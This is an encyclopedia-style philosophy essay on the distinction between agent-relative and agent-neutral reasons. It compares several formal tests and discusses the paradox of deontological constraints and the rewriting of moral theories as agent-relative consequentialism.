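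The expectations in this principle are presumably the agent's own, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. Stating the principle therefore requires a free p that does not look trivial, so the reasons are agent-relative. Ridge sees no obvious way to avoid this result on Nagel's test, Parfit's, Pettit's or his own. He suggests that we may need to separate value from reasons. Happiness would then be a neutral good, which would explain why the theory seems neutral, but our reasons to promote it would be relative because they depend on what we expect. This separation would conflict with T. M. Scanlon's "buck-passing" account, on which calling something valuable just indicates that there are reasons.

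Parfit's test for theories supports neutrality more than Ridge allows. Fred and Hema both aim for people to be happy, and Fred uses his probabilities to choose a means to that aim. If his ultimate aim were instead that the happiness *he expects* be as great as possible, he could pursue it by avoiding bad news or by taking a drug that made him an optimist, which no utilitarian recommends. If Hema shows Fred the trial, they will probably vote the same way, whereas no amount of evidence would make two egoists want the same person to have the last beer. Parfit's test for reasons still gives Ridge's answer, because Hema has no reason to vote for the filters, though she could do so as easily as Fred.

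The scope test, which is not on Ridge's list, can classify the rule as relative or neutral, depending on how we translate it. If x must ensure that [the happiness x expects is as great as possible], the rule is relative. But this is a poor translation, because Fred could comply with it by taking the drug. Hammerton's wording for maximizing rules already has an x in the verb, "bring it about, to the greatest degree that x can, that". We could use a verb that also mentions evidence, such as "do what x's evidence most favours as a way of bringing it about that [there is maximal happiness in the world]". The brackets then contain no x, so the rule is neutral.

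As with rule (1), though, the verb can hide the reference to the agent. "Bring it about among x's friends that [there is maximal well-being]" has no x in its brackets either, but it restates rule (7). To prevent this, we would have to allow verbs to refer to x's abilities and evidence, which affect how well x can pursue a goal, but not to x's friends, who affect which goal it is.

Utilitarians could avoid the problem by using one set of probabilities for everyone, perhaps those that all the existing evidence supports. The principle would then mention no agent. But Fred, who has never heard of the later trial, would be wrong to vote for the filters, and many people adopt the expected version to avoid such conclusions. Treating Fred's evidence as an enabler doesn't help either, because the fact it enabled would have to be something like the fact that the filters would help 100 people. If the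 filters don't work, there is no such fact, yet on the expected version Fred should still vote for them.

### Do all rules require the same of everyone?

Schroeder (2010), in *Ought, Agents, and Actions*, traces much of the distinction's apparent importance to an assumption about the word "ought". His example is Luckless Larry, who has lost his parents, his siblings, his wife, his job and his health insurance and now has kidney disease. If there is any justice in the world, Larry ought to win the lottery. But if Larry asks for advice about what he ought to do, nobody would tell him to win the lottery, because he isn't able to and we couldn't hold him accountable for failing. Schroeder calls the first "ought" evaluative and the second deliberative.

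Schroeder argues that the deliberative "ought" relates a person to an action. John Broome and Ralph Wedgwood thought that it relates a person to a proposition, something that can be true or false, such as that Larry sees a doctor. Schroeder objects that if they were right, we could ask whether Fred "ought that Hema exercise daily", and that no one can make sense of this question. Broome and Wedgwood embraced such questions as a discovery, although Broome later moderated his view.

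Schroeder treats an action as a kind of property, something that different people can do. Franz and Hans can both refrain from murder, so a morality that forbids murder requires the same thing of both. Their requirements look different only if we express them as propositions, that Franz does not murder and that Hans does not murder. Schroeder thinks that expressing them this way has made deontological ethics seem more peculiar than it is. Critics ask why morality should give Franz and Hans different instructions, each to keep his own hands clean, when consequentialism gives everyone the same ones. If Schroeder is right, deontology also gives everyone the same instructions.

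The same reasoning applies to the other odd-numbered rules. All parents can care for their own children, and anyone can maximize their own well-being, so even egoism requires the same of Fred and Hema. Schroeder still accepts one uncontroversial distinction, between reasons that any possible agent has and reasons that only some agents have. But he denies that it separates consequentialists from deontologists unless reasons count in favour of propositions. He had also argued earlier, in *Reasons and agent-neutrality* (2007), that we should explain "a reason to do A" in terms of a reason for someone to do A, not the other way round.

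Hammerton takes Schroeder's argument to imply that the distinction collapses, and replies that an action can itself have a proposition as its content. For example, ensuring that a door is locked is an action whose content is "the door is locked". If Franz and Hans must each act such that they do not kill, filling in the agent gives different contents, namely that Franz does not kill and that Hans does not kill. If each must bring it about that there is minimal killing, the content is the same for both.

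This restores a formal difference, and Schroeder has no obvious reason to deny it. But it does not refute his defence of deontology. Franz and Hans can still say that morality requires the same thing of them, not murdering, and that the contents differ only because a different person is doing it in each case. The difference matters when we ask about outcomes, since two people who have reason to do the same thing, such as drink the last beer, can still want different things to happen.

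Schroeder's argument does not affect Nagel's and Pettit's tests, because they depend only on the consideration that supplies a reason. The reason not to murder is naturally stated as "it would be a murder". Stated that way, it is neutral by both tests, whether it favours an action or a proposition.

Schroeder's view of "ought" is also controversial. Skibra (2022), in *Ought and agency*, accepts that there are two readings but explains the difference another way. In his example, Tom has promised Bill a dance and then ignored him all evening. Tom ought to dance with Bill, but it would be perverse to say that Bill has a duty to dance with Tom, although the same dance would satisfy both duties. Schroeder would say that "ought" has a special sense here. Skibra thinks that the phrase after "ought" acquires an unspoken element that identifies Tom as the agent. He leaves the consequences for ethics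 to later work, but on his analysis what ought to happen seems to involve Tom after all. The requirements on Franz and Hans would then differ in the way that Schroeder denies.

### Shared aims with unequal weights

Many people think every child's welfare matters, but that their own child's matters more to what they should do. Suppose each parent must maximize the total well-being of all children, counting her own child's twice. If Pia and Omar are the only children affected, Fred and Hema should compare three outcomes as follows.

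| Outcome | Pia's well-being | Omar's well-being | Fred's weighted total | Hema's weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 3 | 15 | 12 |
| B | 3 | 6 | 12 | 15 |
| C | 5 | 6 | 16 | 17 |

Fred and Hema agree that C is best and disagree about A and B. Fred would prefer A to C only if he gave Pia's well-being more than three times the normal weight. The rule is agent-relative under all four tests because we cannot state it without mentioning each parent's own child. It would still be agent-relative if parents gave their own child's well-being only 1.01 times the normal weight, although Fred and Hema would then hardly ever disagree, so the label does not measure how far people's aims diverge.

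In this case, Fred's weighted total is always the ordinary total plus Pia's well-being a second time. In outcome A, for example, it is 9 plus 6. We can therefore split the rule into a neutral reason to promote the well-being of all children and a relative reason for Fred to promote his own child's. This resembles the view in Nagel's postscript to *The Possibility of Altruism*, where a relative reason can add something to the corresponding neutral reason.

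However, Fred might have only one reason, which is stronger for him than for other people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a view of this kind that Löschke defended in 2020 and 2021. He holds that all value may be neutral, and that the agent's perspective on that value can make a reason's strength relative even if its status as a reason is not. On this view, everyone has a reason to help Pia, namely that it would benefit a child, and this reason is twice as strong for Fred as for Hema.

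Fred ranks the three outcomes the same way on both accounts, but the tests do not treat the accounts alike. "It would benefit a child" contains no free p and no pronoun, so Nagel, Pettit and Ridge would have to call the reason neutral. Nagel's formula implies that p has a prima facie reason but does not specify how strong it is. Parfit's test for theories classifies the resulting principle as relative because Fred and Hema still disagree about A and B. So does the scope test, since the brackets have to mention x's child to get the weights right. We could revise Nagel's and Pettit's tests to check whether the agent appears in whatever determines a reason's strength, as well as in the reason itself. They would then agree with Parfit's test and the scope test.

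Ridge groups Löschke's view with definitions that depend on the perspective from which people can recognize a reason. He rejects these as definitions because they fail his requirement that egoists' reasons count uncontroversially as agent-relative. This is a good objection to replacing the usual tests with Löschke's account, but reasons could still vary in strength from one person to another.

### The verdicts compared

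| Case | Common aims (Parfit) | Free variable (Nagel, Ridge) | Back-reference (Pettit) | Scope (Hammerton) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parental duty with the condition outside the brackets | Relative | Relative, but neutral for Ridge if parenthood is an enabler | Relative | Neutral if we allow that form, otherwise relative |
| Maximize expected general happiness | Neutral as a theory, but gives relative reasons | Relative | Relative | Neutral if the verb mentions the agent's evidence |
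| Do not murder, as an action that everyone must do | Relative if aims are outcomes, neutral if they are actions | Neutral | Neutral | Relative |
| Own child's well-being counts double | Relative | Relative | Relative | Relative |
| Same reason for everyone, but stronger for parents | Relative | Neutral | Neutral | Relative |

Two egoists have conflicting goals and two utilitarians do not. None of the puzzles removes that difference, so these disagreements are not enough to conclude that there is no distinction. If Schroeder's argument succeeds, we cannot describe the difference by saying that egoists must do different things.

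A more modest conclusion is that the labels apply only to basic principles that we have stated in full. This deals with the duty of doctors, and it helps with the expected-happiness principle if that principle follows from a neutral goal together with general advice about acting under uncertainty. It also helps with indirect consequentialism, on which people should follow rules such as "care for your own children" because doing so has the best results. Those rules are relative, but they rest on a neutral basic principle. In *On Defending Deontology*, McNaughton and Rawling had to modify the standard account of how consequentialism differs from deontology so that such theories would still count as consequentialist. Restricting the labels to basic principles does not settle every case, because the rule against murder may be as basic as any, and the scope test and Nagel's test still disagree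 about it.

The scope test, like Parfit's test for theories, classifies goals, while Nagel's and Pettit's tests classify considerations. In the last row of the table, a third thing, the strength of a reason, can vary from person to person, so Lerm's two senses of the labels may not be enough.

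## Must a rule against killing be agent-relative?

Rule (1), that each agent must not kill innocent people, is agent-relative on the scope test and agent-neutral on Nagel's and Pettit's tests. Most philosophers accept the scope test's classification because they think the rule's relativity solves an old puzzle about constraints.

### The paradox of constraints

Suppose a gang will kill five strangers unless Hema kills one. A constraint against killing forbids her to do so. But if killing is bad, five killings are worse than one, and it seems perverse for a rule against killing to require the outcome with more killings.

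It doesn't help to add that killing is much worse than ordinary death. Consequentialists can say this too, and use it to condemn a surgeon who kills one patient to give her organs to five others who are dying. If a killing is ten times as bad as an ordinary death, the surgeon causes 10 units of badness to prevent 5. But the gang's victims would also be killed, so Hema would cause 10 units to prevent 50. However bad we took killing to be, she would prevent five times as much badness as she caused.

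The standard answer is that rule (1) gives Hema the aim that she not kill, rather than the aim that there be little killing. In *Agent-neutral deontology*, Dougherty (2011) calls the resulting picture the "Textbook View". On this view, consequentialists think people in Hema's position should kill and deontologists think they should not, and the two sides disagree because only deontology is agent-relative.

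This answer invites the objection that Hema is letting five people die to keep her own hands clean. Dougherty finds it hard to believe that keeping one's hands clean could be an important moral reason, let alone one that justifies more deaths. A defender of the standard answer can reply that the objection confuses what a rule requires with the motives of people who obey it. Hema may refuse because of what she would be doing to the one stranger, without thinking about her own record. Similarly, a father who feeds his own daughter first isn't being self-indulgent, although his duty is agent-relative. The reply defends Hema's character but doesn't resolve the paradox, because we still need to know why what she would do to one person matters more to her decision than what the gang will do to five.

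### Dougherty's neutral constraint

Dougherty thinks deontologists can avoid the charge altogether by making the constraint neutral. In his version of the case, the Mafia will kill two strangers unless you kill a third. Applied to Hema, his argument is as follows.

1. A constraint forbids Hema to kill the one, even though the Mafia will then kill two.
2. A deontologist can hold that a bystander should also oppose Hema's killing him, and should stop her if possible.
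3. Hema and the bystander then share an aim, that no one kills to prevent more killings by others.
4. The rule "each agent should ensure that no one kills to prevent more killings by others" gives everyone this aim. In canonical form it has no x in its brackets, so it is neutral.
5. The rule forbids Hema to kill the stranger, so it is also a constraint.
6. Some deontological theories are therefore agent-neutral.

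Dougherty finds it attractive that everyone would then "share a moral vision". Since the bystander opposes the killing as much as Hema does, her refusal no longer looks like a wish to avoid dirty hands. He adds that any relative constraint of this kind becomes neutral if we replace "she does not" with "no one does".

Dougherty also argues against the Textbook View by imagining a theorist who wants everyone to bring about the impersonally best outcome, but who thinks that one killing that prevents two others makes an outcome worse than the two would have. She would also tell Hema not to kill. Dougherty doesn't think this ranking is correct, and he doubts that anyone has seriously defended such a theory. He uses it only to show that a single ranking of outcomes for everybody need not favour killing the one.

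### Hammerton's reply

Hammerton (2017), in *Is Agent-Neutral Deontology Possible?*, argues that Dougherty's rule is agent-neutral on some readings and a constraint on others, but never both. He uses the term "preventive killing" for a killing committed to prevent more killings by others. In his test case, Tom and Mary are each about to commit a preventive killing, and you can stop them only by committing one yourself, perhaps because the horror of seeing it would make them give up. A genuine constraint has to forbid you from killing in this case.

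| Reading of Dougherty's rule | Neutral? | Verdict on stopping Tom and Mary |
|---|---|---|
| Guarantee that no preventive killing ever happens | Yes | You break the rule whatever you do |
| Ensure that none happens, when you are able to | Yes | None, since you can't prevent all of them |
| Ensure this as best you can, and at least commit none yourself | No | Don't kill |
| Ensure this as best you can, and otherwise keep the number as low as possible | Yes | Kill |

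Only the third reading gives the verdict that a constraint requires, because it requires each agent to give priority to not killing anyone herself. Someone could keep the rule neutral by adding a second rule against killing to prevent preventive killings, but a similar case one level up would then require a third rule, and so on without end.

Hammerton therefore considers a rule that covers every level at once, adapted from a suggestion Dougherty made to him. One killing is "causally upstream" of another if its absence partly explains why the other happens. The Mafia kill the two strangers because Hema did not kill the one, so her killing would be upstream of theirs. The new rule requires each agent, as best she can, to bring about outcome O1 rather than outcome O2 whenever O2 contains a killing that is upstream of all the killings in O1. This rule is neutral, and it forbids you to kill in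 order to stop Tom and Mary.

Hammerton objects to the neutral rule with a case about car keys. You and Ethel share a car, and you both want Joe dead. Tonight you must leave the keys in one of two places. In one, Ethel will find them first tomorrow and drive off to kill Joe. In the other, you will find them first, and you know you are too weak-willed to resist killing him yourself. The neutral rule gives no guidance here, because neither killing is upstream of the other: neither of you would be killing Joe to prevent the other from doing so. Hammerton thinks any deontologist must tell you to leave the keys for Ethel, since your first responsibility is to ensure that you don't kill.

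This case is weaker than it looks. The verdict follows from a rule that each agent should *ensure* that she does not kill, but Hammerton translates rule (1) with "act such that", and he indexes the rule about the bride's promise to moments. If we index rule (1) to moments too, it forbids you to kill Joe tomorrow but does not cover where you put the keys tonight. People may also have a duty to guard against their own future wrongdoing, which would be agent-relative, but a deontologist could accept the constraint without accepting that duty. The Tom and Mary objection still works against Dougherty's original rule.

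### What bystanders should prefer

Kieran Setiya argued for agent-neutral constraints in "Must Consequentialists Kill?" (2018) by asking what people should want to happen instead of what they should ensure. As Richard Chappell summarizes the argument in *Iterating Badness in the Paradox of Deontology* (2017), when you should not harm one person to benefit others, you generally should not want anyone else to do so either. If so, the preference that fits our ordinary judgments about killing is the same for Hema, Fred and everyone else.

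Setiya defines consequentialism as the conjunction of two theses, which Chappell quotes in *Drawing the Consequentialism / Deontology Distinction* (2017). The first is that you should do one of the available actions whose consequences you should prefer to all the rest. The second is that descriptions of the consequences, without any indexical reference to you, determine which ones you should prefer. Since everyone should prefer that Hema not kill the one stranger, a consequentialist in this sense can tell her not to. Chappell thinks the definition is both too strong and too weak, but the claim about what everyone should prefer doesn't depend on it.

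The alternative is that Hema should prefer not to kill while bystanders should hope that she does. In *Why Constraints are Agent Neutral* (2021), Chappell argues that this is a mistake. This is part of his case against constraints. He thinks they trivialize killing, and that deontologists' last way to avoid this result is to say that the agent and the bystanders should have different preferences.

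A bystander may not have to side with Hema's refusal. A mother whose son is one of the five would surely hope that Hema kills the one, though she is not neutral. An impartial stranger might think it wrong for Hema to kill the one and still be glad afterwards that the five were alive. Setiya can allow for this relief if it is about the survivors and not the killing. But it is harder to say what the stranger should have wanted before Hema chose.

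In *Setiya on Consequentialism and Constraints* (2021), Ryan Cox and Hammerton accept a plausible link between what an agent must do and what others should prefer that she do, but they dispute the order of explanation. They argue that in one case the agent has a neutral reason only because she has an agent-relative one. On that view, the bystander wants Hema not to kill because it would be wrong for Hema, so the shared preference can't be what makes it wrong. In *Consequentializing Constraints*, Portmore finds it deeply implausible that people should give priority to minimizing the promises that others break to prevent more promise-breaking. He points out that even Setiya suggests that each of us should prefer, other things being equal, that someone else break a promise rather than ourselves, and that preference refers to the person who has it.

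### The victim's status

If the wrongness of Hema's act comes first, something must explain it, and several philosophers look for the explanation in the victim. Kamm (2013), in *Who Turned the Trolley?*, treats constraints as rights that reflect the status of persons, an idea she had developed since the late 1980s in terms of inviolability. How inviolable people are depends on what morality permits others to do to them, not on what actually happens to them. If morality permitted Hema to kill one person to save five from being murdered, all six would be people whom others may kill for that purpose. Under a constraint, no one may kill any of the six for that purpose. The gang wrong the five by murdering them, but the murders do not lower the victims' status, because they remain impermissible.

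This explains why respect for inviolability doesn't require Hema to minimize violations. She can't make people more inviolable by killing one of them, because nothing she does changes what morality permits. The explanation also answers the charge about clean hands, since her reason to refuse concerns the stranger, not herself. Eric Mack, the one dissenter named in Ridge's notes, argued in 1998 that deontic restrictions are not agent-relative, and he too focuses on the people they protect.

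McNaughton and Rawling reject defences of this kind by Kamm, Warren Quinn and Nagel, because these defences base constraints on a value. Like W. D. Ross, they hold that what is right is independent of what is good, so a constraint needs no such support. The argument from inviolability also has a gap. It might be better for people to have a high status, but this doesn't show that they have it.

*Shouldn't it matter to the victim?*, an essay from the blog Hands and Cities, raises another objection. Maria will die unless she reaches a hospital soon. In one case, she passes Wilfred, who is hurt and will die without her help. In another, Wilfred is healthy but stuck on a narrow bridge, and she can get through only by driving over him. Many people think she may save herself in the first case but not in the second. But the essay suggests that Wilfred has no reason to care whether someone kills him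 or lets him die, because he loses the same life either way. If the difference is important enough for Maria to give up her life, it is strange that it shouldn't matter to the person she gives it up for. Answering that he has reason to care about being wronged would be circular, since the difference was supposed to explain why killing him wrongs him.

A defender of inviolability can reply that status isn't meant to be an interest. People can object to being the sort of thing that others may use, even if being used does them no extra harm. The essay's answer is that claims with no basis in anything people have reason to care about seem arbitrary. Neither side has an argument that should persuade the other, but the objection shows that "for the victim's sake" can't have its usual meaning here.

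### A Kantian route through the will

In 2009 Ridge suggested that a constraint could follow from a neutral end together with a fact about agency. Everyone might share the end that people's wills be good, for example, where a good will refuses to treat others as mere means. The fact about agency is that nobody controls another person's will. Hema can lock the gang's door or give in to their threat, but she can't make their choices for them. She can directly make only her own will good, so she serves the common end by refusing to kill.

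If the gang have decided to kill five people unless Hema kills one, their wills are already bad. Killing the one would save the five, but it would not improve the gang's wills, and it would add a bad choice of her own. The goal also makes no reference to Hema. Her position matters only because it determines what she can do, and the wording of rules had to allow for such abilities anyway.

But people do influence one another's wills. Suppose one killing would so horrify Tom and Mary that they gave up killing permanently and came to see why it was wrong. Hema would then do more for the shared end by killing than by refusing. Ridge has to say that this kind of influence doesn't count, perhaps because a will is good only through its owner's free choice. If he says instead that each person is answerable only for her own will, he brings back the priority on oneself that his proposal was supposed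 to explain.

### Buckland's case against relativity

In *Agent-Relativity and the Status of Deontological Restrictions*, Buckland (2021) argues that agent-relativity can't ground constraints. He says Hammerton's argument is circular because Hammerton can show that deontology must be agent-relative only by assuming from the start that agents have a special responsibility for their own acts. The charge is fair for the car keys case, where Hammerton does assume that your priority is with yourself. It doesn't affect the case of Tom and Mary, which requires only the usual definition of a constraint.

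Buckland's main argument starts from Parfit's idea of aims:

1. Rule (1) is relative only if it gives each agent a different aim.
2. A different aim for Hema is that she bring about a world in which she does not kill.
3. The rightness of her act would then depend on the world it produces.
4. Her own killing could have special weight only if that world were worse relative to her than one in which others kill.
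5. The rule would therefore belong to a consequentialism that ranks outcomes differently for each agent, not to deontology.

He concedes at step 4 that someone could explain the rule by the victim's inviolability instead. But he says the reference to the agent would then be empty, because only Hema could perform Hema's acts. He calls it "morally narcissistic" to base a constraint on the agent's special responsibility for not violating it. By his test, "do not murder" is agent-neutral because it involves no special relation to the victim.

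He is right that Hema's authorship does not explain why she must not kill the stranger. "It would be my killing" is a poor answer to someone who asks what is wrong with killing him. But the reference to her makes a difference, because removing it, as with Ridge's assault principle, would give her a reason to stop the gang. The paradox is the conflict between that reason and the constraint.

The victim's status can't remove the reference to the agent either. The fact that the stranger is inviolable doesn't by itself settle what Hema should do. If it gave her a reason to make violations as rare as possible, she would have to kill him. For the constraint to hold, his status must give her a reason not to violate it herself, and Fred a reason not to violate it himself. Buckland can call these reasons neutral because they come from the same fact about the stranger, but they still give Hema and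 Fred different aims. If Hema could stop Fred from killing two people only by killing one, her reason would count against killing the one, even though Fred would then kill two.

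## Agent-relative value and theories rewritten as consequentialism

Buckland objected that if rule (1) gives each person a different aim, it belongs to a consequentialism that ranks outcomes differently for each agent. Several philosophers have defended such a theory. Hammerton's *Relativized Rankings* (2020) traces it to Amartya Sen, who proposed it in "Rights and Agency" (1982) and defended it the following year. Earlier consequentialists had generally assumed that one outcome is simply better or worse than another. Sen made the ranking depend on the position of the person evaluating the outcomes, including whether that person acts in them. On this view, called evaluator relativity, goodness is a relation between an outcome and a person, so an outcome can be better relative to Fred and worse relative to Hema without either being mistaken.

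"Worse relative to Hema" does not mean "worse for Hema". Hammerton imagines a murderer who will kill Azra and another innocent person unless Azra kills a third. Killing would be better for Azra, since she would survive, but Sen's followers can say that it would be morally worse relative to her. They also don't have to say that this depends on what Azra thinks or wants.

### A ranking for each agent

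The theory has three steps.

1. Count as the outcome of an act everything that would be the case if the agent did it, including the fact that she did it.
2. For each agent x, rank the possible outcomes from worst to best relative to x.
3. Call an act by x right if and only if no alternative open to x has an outcome that ranks higher relative to x.

If everyone has the same ranking, this is ordinary consequentialism. If each person's ranking depends only on their own welfare, it is egoism.

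Suppose again that a gang will kill five strangers unless Hema kills one. Each killing counts as 1 unit of badness, except that a killing by Hema counts as 10 relative to her. Fred is a bystander.

| Outcome | Badness relative to Hema | Badness relative to Fred |
|---|---|---|
| Hema kills one and the gang kill nobody | 10 | 1 |
| Hema refuses and the gang kill five | 5 | 5 |

Hema should refuse, although her refusal has the worse outcome relative to Fred. The extra weight makes a difference because it applies only to her own killings. Under step 3, the rightness of her act depends on her own ranking, so Fred has to agree that she was right to refuse.

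With these numbers, Hema should kill one person to stop eleven killings. A theorist who thinks she should never do so needs a different weight. S. Andrew Schroeder's *Consequentializing and Its Consequences* describes restating an absolute ban on lying as the claim that each agent should give infinite disvalue to her own lies. Taken literally, this would make two of her lies no worse than one. James Dreier's version avoids the problem by ranking outcomes first by the agent's own violations and using other considerations only to break ties.

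In *Agent-Relative Restrictions and Agent-Relative Value*, Emet (2010) argues that a single ranking for everyone could not do this. Suppose that neither Hema nor Fred may kill one person to stop the other from killing two. A single ranking would have to put "Hema kills one" below "Fred kills two", and "Fred kills one" below "Hema kills two". But "Fred kills two" is surely worse than "Fred kills one", and "Hema kills two" is worse than "Hema kills one". Together, these four comparisons make each outcome worse than itself. Ranking killings that prevent other killings as especially bad would break the circle, but it leads to the difficulties that Hammerton found in Dougherty's neutral constraint.

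### Why the ranking also needs a time

The ranking in the table adds up all the killings Hema ever commits, so it is a version of rule (9), to minimize one's own killings, and not rule (1). Hammerton illustrates the difference with Raskolnikov, who knows that he will soon give in to an urge to kill several people. He can prevent this only by killing one person now, perhaps because the police would then lock him up. If he would otherwise kill three, and each of his killings counts as 10 relative to him, killing now scores 10 and waiting scores 30, so under this ranking he should kill now.

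Portmore accepts this, but Kamm and others think that if Raskolnikov may not kill one person to stop a stranger from killing three, he may not do so to stop his future self either. To match their view, we have to make the ranking relative to a time as well as an agent, so that the same person has different aims at different times. Relative to Raskolnikov now, a killing he commits now counts as 10 and every other killing counts as 1, including those he will commit later. Killing now (10) is therefore worse than waiting (3). When that later time comes, the killings he could commit then count as 10 each, and he ought not to commit them either.

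Hammerton also considers rankings relative to places and to possible worlds, which Dreier explored in 2018. He sees no need for place-relative rankings, because even if people have stronger duties to those who are physically closer, everyone can agree, wherever they are, that it is good for people to help those nearest to them. A world-relative ranking could apply to the choice of whether to create many happy people at a small cost to those who already exist. Creating them is best if we do it, because their good lives then count, but not creating them is best if we don't, because nobody has then missed out on those lives. Such a ranking can't help anyone make the choice, because it depends on what they choose.

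### The parent with one dose

Hammerton's other main example concerns a father whose daughter and two other children have been bitten by a snake. He has one dose of antivenom, enough to save either his daughter, who needs all of it, or the other two, who need half each. Let the father be Fred, his daughter Pia, and the other two children Leo and Hema's son Omar. Each life saved counts as 1, except that a parent's own child counts as 3 relative to that parent.

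| Outcome | Value relative to Fred | Value relative to Hema | Value relative to a stranger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pia lives | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Omar and Leo live | 2 | 4 | 2 |

Fred ought to give Pia the dose, but a stranger with the dose ought to give it to Omar and Leo. Fred should still hope that the stranger would save Pia, since his ranking depends on whose child she is, not on who saves her. McNaughton and Rawling call this object relativity, while Hema's ranking of killings has what they call author relativity. If we also think Fred must look after Pia himself, we have to add that his neglecting her is worse, relative to him, than several other parents neglecting their children.

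Philip Pettit objected that relative theories lead to a kind of "moral civil war", in which people have to work against one another. Hema's ranking, for example, seems to require her to trick Fred into giving up the dose. Hammerton replies that everyday morality forbids people to manipulate others into acting wrongly. A consequentialist can include this rule by saying that Hema's tricking Fred would be worse relative to her than his not saving Omar. The cases where parents all do worse by each favouring their own child need a similar adjustment that ranks outcomes where the parents cooperate above the others. Hammerton admits that this seems somewhat ad hoc.

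### Can every theory be rewritten?

Dreier suggested in 1993 that the same method works for any moral theory. We can take whatever features of acts the theory treats as relevant and count them as features of the outcomes. If a theory forbids breaking promises, we count a broken promise as a bad consequence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* gives his later, more exact thesis that every plausible non-consequentialist theory has a consequentialist counterpart that gives the same verdicts about right and wrong in every possible world.

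We can find a theory's consequentialist counterpart mechanically, using what Portmore calls the Footian Procedure, after Philippa Foot. We rank the outcome of each act the theory permits above the outcome of each alternative it forbids. For example, to rewrite the view that people must obey the Ten Commandments because God wills it, we rank outcomes in which the agent breaks a commandment below those in which she doesn't. The new theory forbids the same acts, but it says they are wrong because of how their outcomes rank instead of because of God's will.

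Philosophers have done this for different purposes:

- Dreier and Jennie Louise think that a theory and its counterpart are the same theory in different notation, as 100 degrees Celsius and 212 degrees Fahrenheit are the same temperature. If so, it doesn't matter whether we call a theory consequentialist. Louise makes rankings relative to times as well as agents.
- Michael Smith holds that what is best relative to a person is what that person has most reason to desire. Fred may have more reason than Hema to want Pia to live. But Smith also points out that if we define value by what each person would prefer with fully informed and coherent preferences, everyone's preferences might turn out to be the same. Value would then be relative to agents in form, although everyone had the same ranking.
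- Portmore wants a consequentialist theory that he can believe. He bases the ranking on what the agent ought to prefer, and he adjusts his judgments about preferences and about right acts until they fit together. He therefore doesn't have to reproduce every verdict of the theory he starts from.

To account for permissions, a consequentialist theory needs more than one ranking of outcomes for each agent. Suppose you have two painkillers and need both to relieve your pain, while two strangers in equal pain need only one each. Most people think you may either keep the tablets or give them away. Portmore's "Schefflerian utilitarianism" allows both by ranking outcomes once by other people's welfare and once by everyone's welfare, with yours counted ten times. An act is wrong only if some alternative ranks higher on both. Keeping the tablets scores 0 and 10, and giving them away scores 2 and 2,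 so neither is wrong.

### Brown's limits

Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, argues that consequentialism would be empty if it could include every theory, and that it can't. He allows the consequentialist to define "the good" as whatever it is that people ought to maximize. He insists only that there be exactly one such thing, which he represents as a single ranking of outcomes from worst to best in which any two outcomes can be compared. He then proves that a theory fits exactly one such ranking if and only if it meets three conditions:

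- *Agent neutrality*: if two people face the same alternatives, the same ones are right for both.
- *No moral dilemmas*: in every choice, at least one alternative is right.
- *Dominance*: if A is right and B is wrong in one choice, B is wrong in every choice where A is also available.

A constraint against killing violates the first condition. If the only options are that Hema kills someone or that Fred does, the constraint requires Hema to choose the outcome in which Fred kills, and Fred to choose the one in which Hema kills. Theories with several absolute prohibitions violate the second condition if the prohibitions can conflict.

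Brown's example of a theory that breaks the third is a satisficing version of utilitarianism, on which an act is right if it produces at least 80 per cent of the well-being that any alternative would. If the options produce 100, 80 and 120 units, those with 100 and 120 are right and the one with 80 is wrong. If we replace the option that produces 120 with one that produces 60, the options with 100 and 80 are both right. So the option with 80 is wrong in the first choice and right in the second, although the option with 100 is available and right in both. Brown finds the same fault in theories like Portmore's that use two rankings.

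An obvious response is to allow relative rankings. Brown considers combining everyone's rankings into one, which would rank items such as "outcome A from Hema's position". What Hema should do depends only on how the items from her position compare with each other, and the same is true of Fred and the items from his. Nothing determines whether "A from Hema's position" ranks above "B from Fred's position", so a theory that fits one combined ranking fits many, and there is still no single thing that everyone ought to maximize.

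Brown also discusses a comparison that he thinks came from Smith. Two runners in a race have the same goal, to win, although each wins by finishing ahead of the other. Perhaps Hema and Fred likewise both ought to maximize the same thing, the good relative to the agent. Schroeder said something similar about Franz and Hans, who can both obey the same instruction not to murder. Brown answers that this common goal doesn't correspond to a unique ranking.

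Brown's paper refutes less of Dreier's thesis than its title suggests. The proof uses agent neutrality only to extend one person's ranking to everyone else. Any theory that meets the other two conditions for Hema fits exactly one ranking for Hema. A constraint can therefore have a counterpart with a separate ranking for each agent, or for each agent at each moment. Brown objects only that this isn't "the" good. He also concedes that if we count only choices people could really face, Hema and Fred may never have exactly the same alternatives. Agent neutrality would then exclude nothing.

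Theories that allow dilemmas or satisficing are harder to rewrite as consequentialism. Dreier dismisses theories with dilemmas as implausible. Martin Peterson suggests a circular ranking, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, so that every option is worse than some alternative. But it is doubtful that a circular ranking can represent which options are better than others.

### What "good relative to x" could mean

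On a view that goes back to G. E. Moore, goodness is a simple, indefinable property. Hammerton observes that if an outcome's goodness is a brute fact, it is hard to see why the outcome would be good relative to some people and not others. Broome also doubted whether agent-relative good makes sense, since it is supposed to be the general good evaluated from my position, not my private well-being.

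Mark Schroeder expresses this doubt most strongly in *Teleology, Agent-Relative Value, and 'Good'* (2007). In a passage that Hammerton quotes, he says of the claim that people shouldn't do what is worse relative to them, "I don't even understand what that means!" He accepts that philosophers can introduce the notion of agent-relative value by stipulation, as physicists introduced the electron, but only if it helps to explain something. Its defenders say it preserves the compelling idea behind consequentialism, that it is always permissible to bring about the best outcome. Schroeder replies that we find this idea compelling when "best" has its ordinary neutral meaning, and that we have no reason to transfer its appeal to "best relative to x".

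In an earlier article, *Not So Promising After All*, Schroeder (2006) argued that if "good" works like an indexical, the theory doesn't deliver what Portmore claimed for it. In the gang example, if Fred uses "best" to mean best relative to Fred, then his statement "Hema may always bring about the best outcome" implies that she may kill the stranger. To avoid this, Fred has to say "the outcome that is best relative to Hema", which is no longer the ordinary idea.

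One reply is that people already talk this way. If a mother in a flood saves two strangers' children and lets her own drown, someone might say that, from her position as a parent, her own child's drowning was worse. The speaker is blaming her, so "worse" has a moral sense. In his thesis, Hammerton argues more systematically that we ordinarily connect rules about maximizing some state of affairs with moral value, and that everyday morality contains agent-relative maximizing rules, so it is already committed to relative value.

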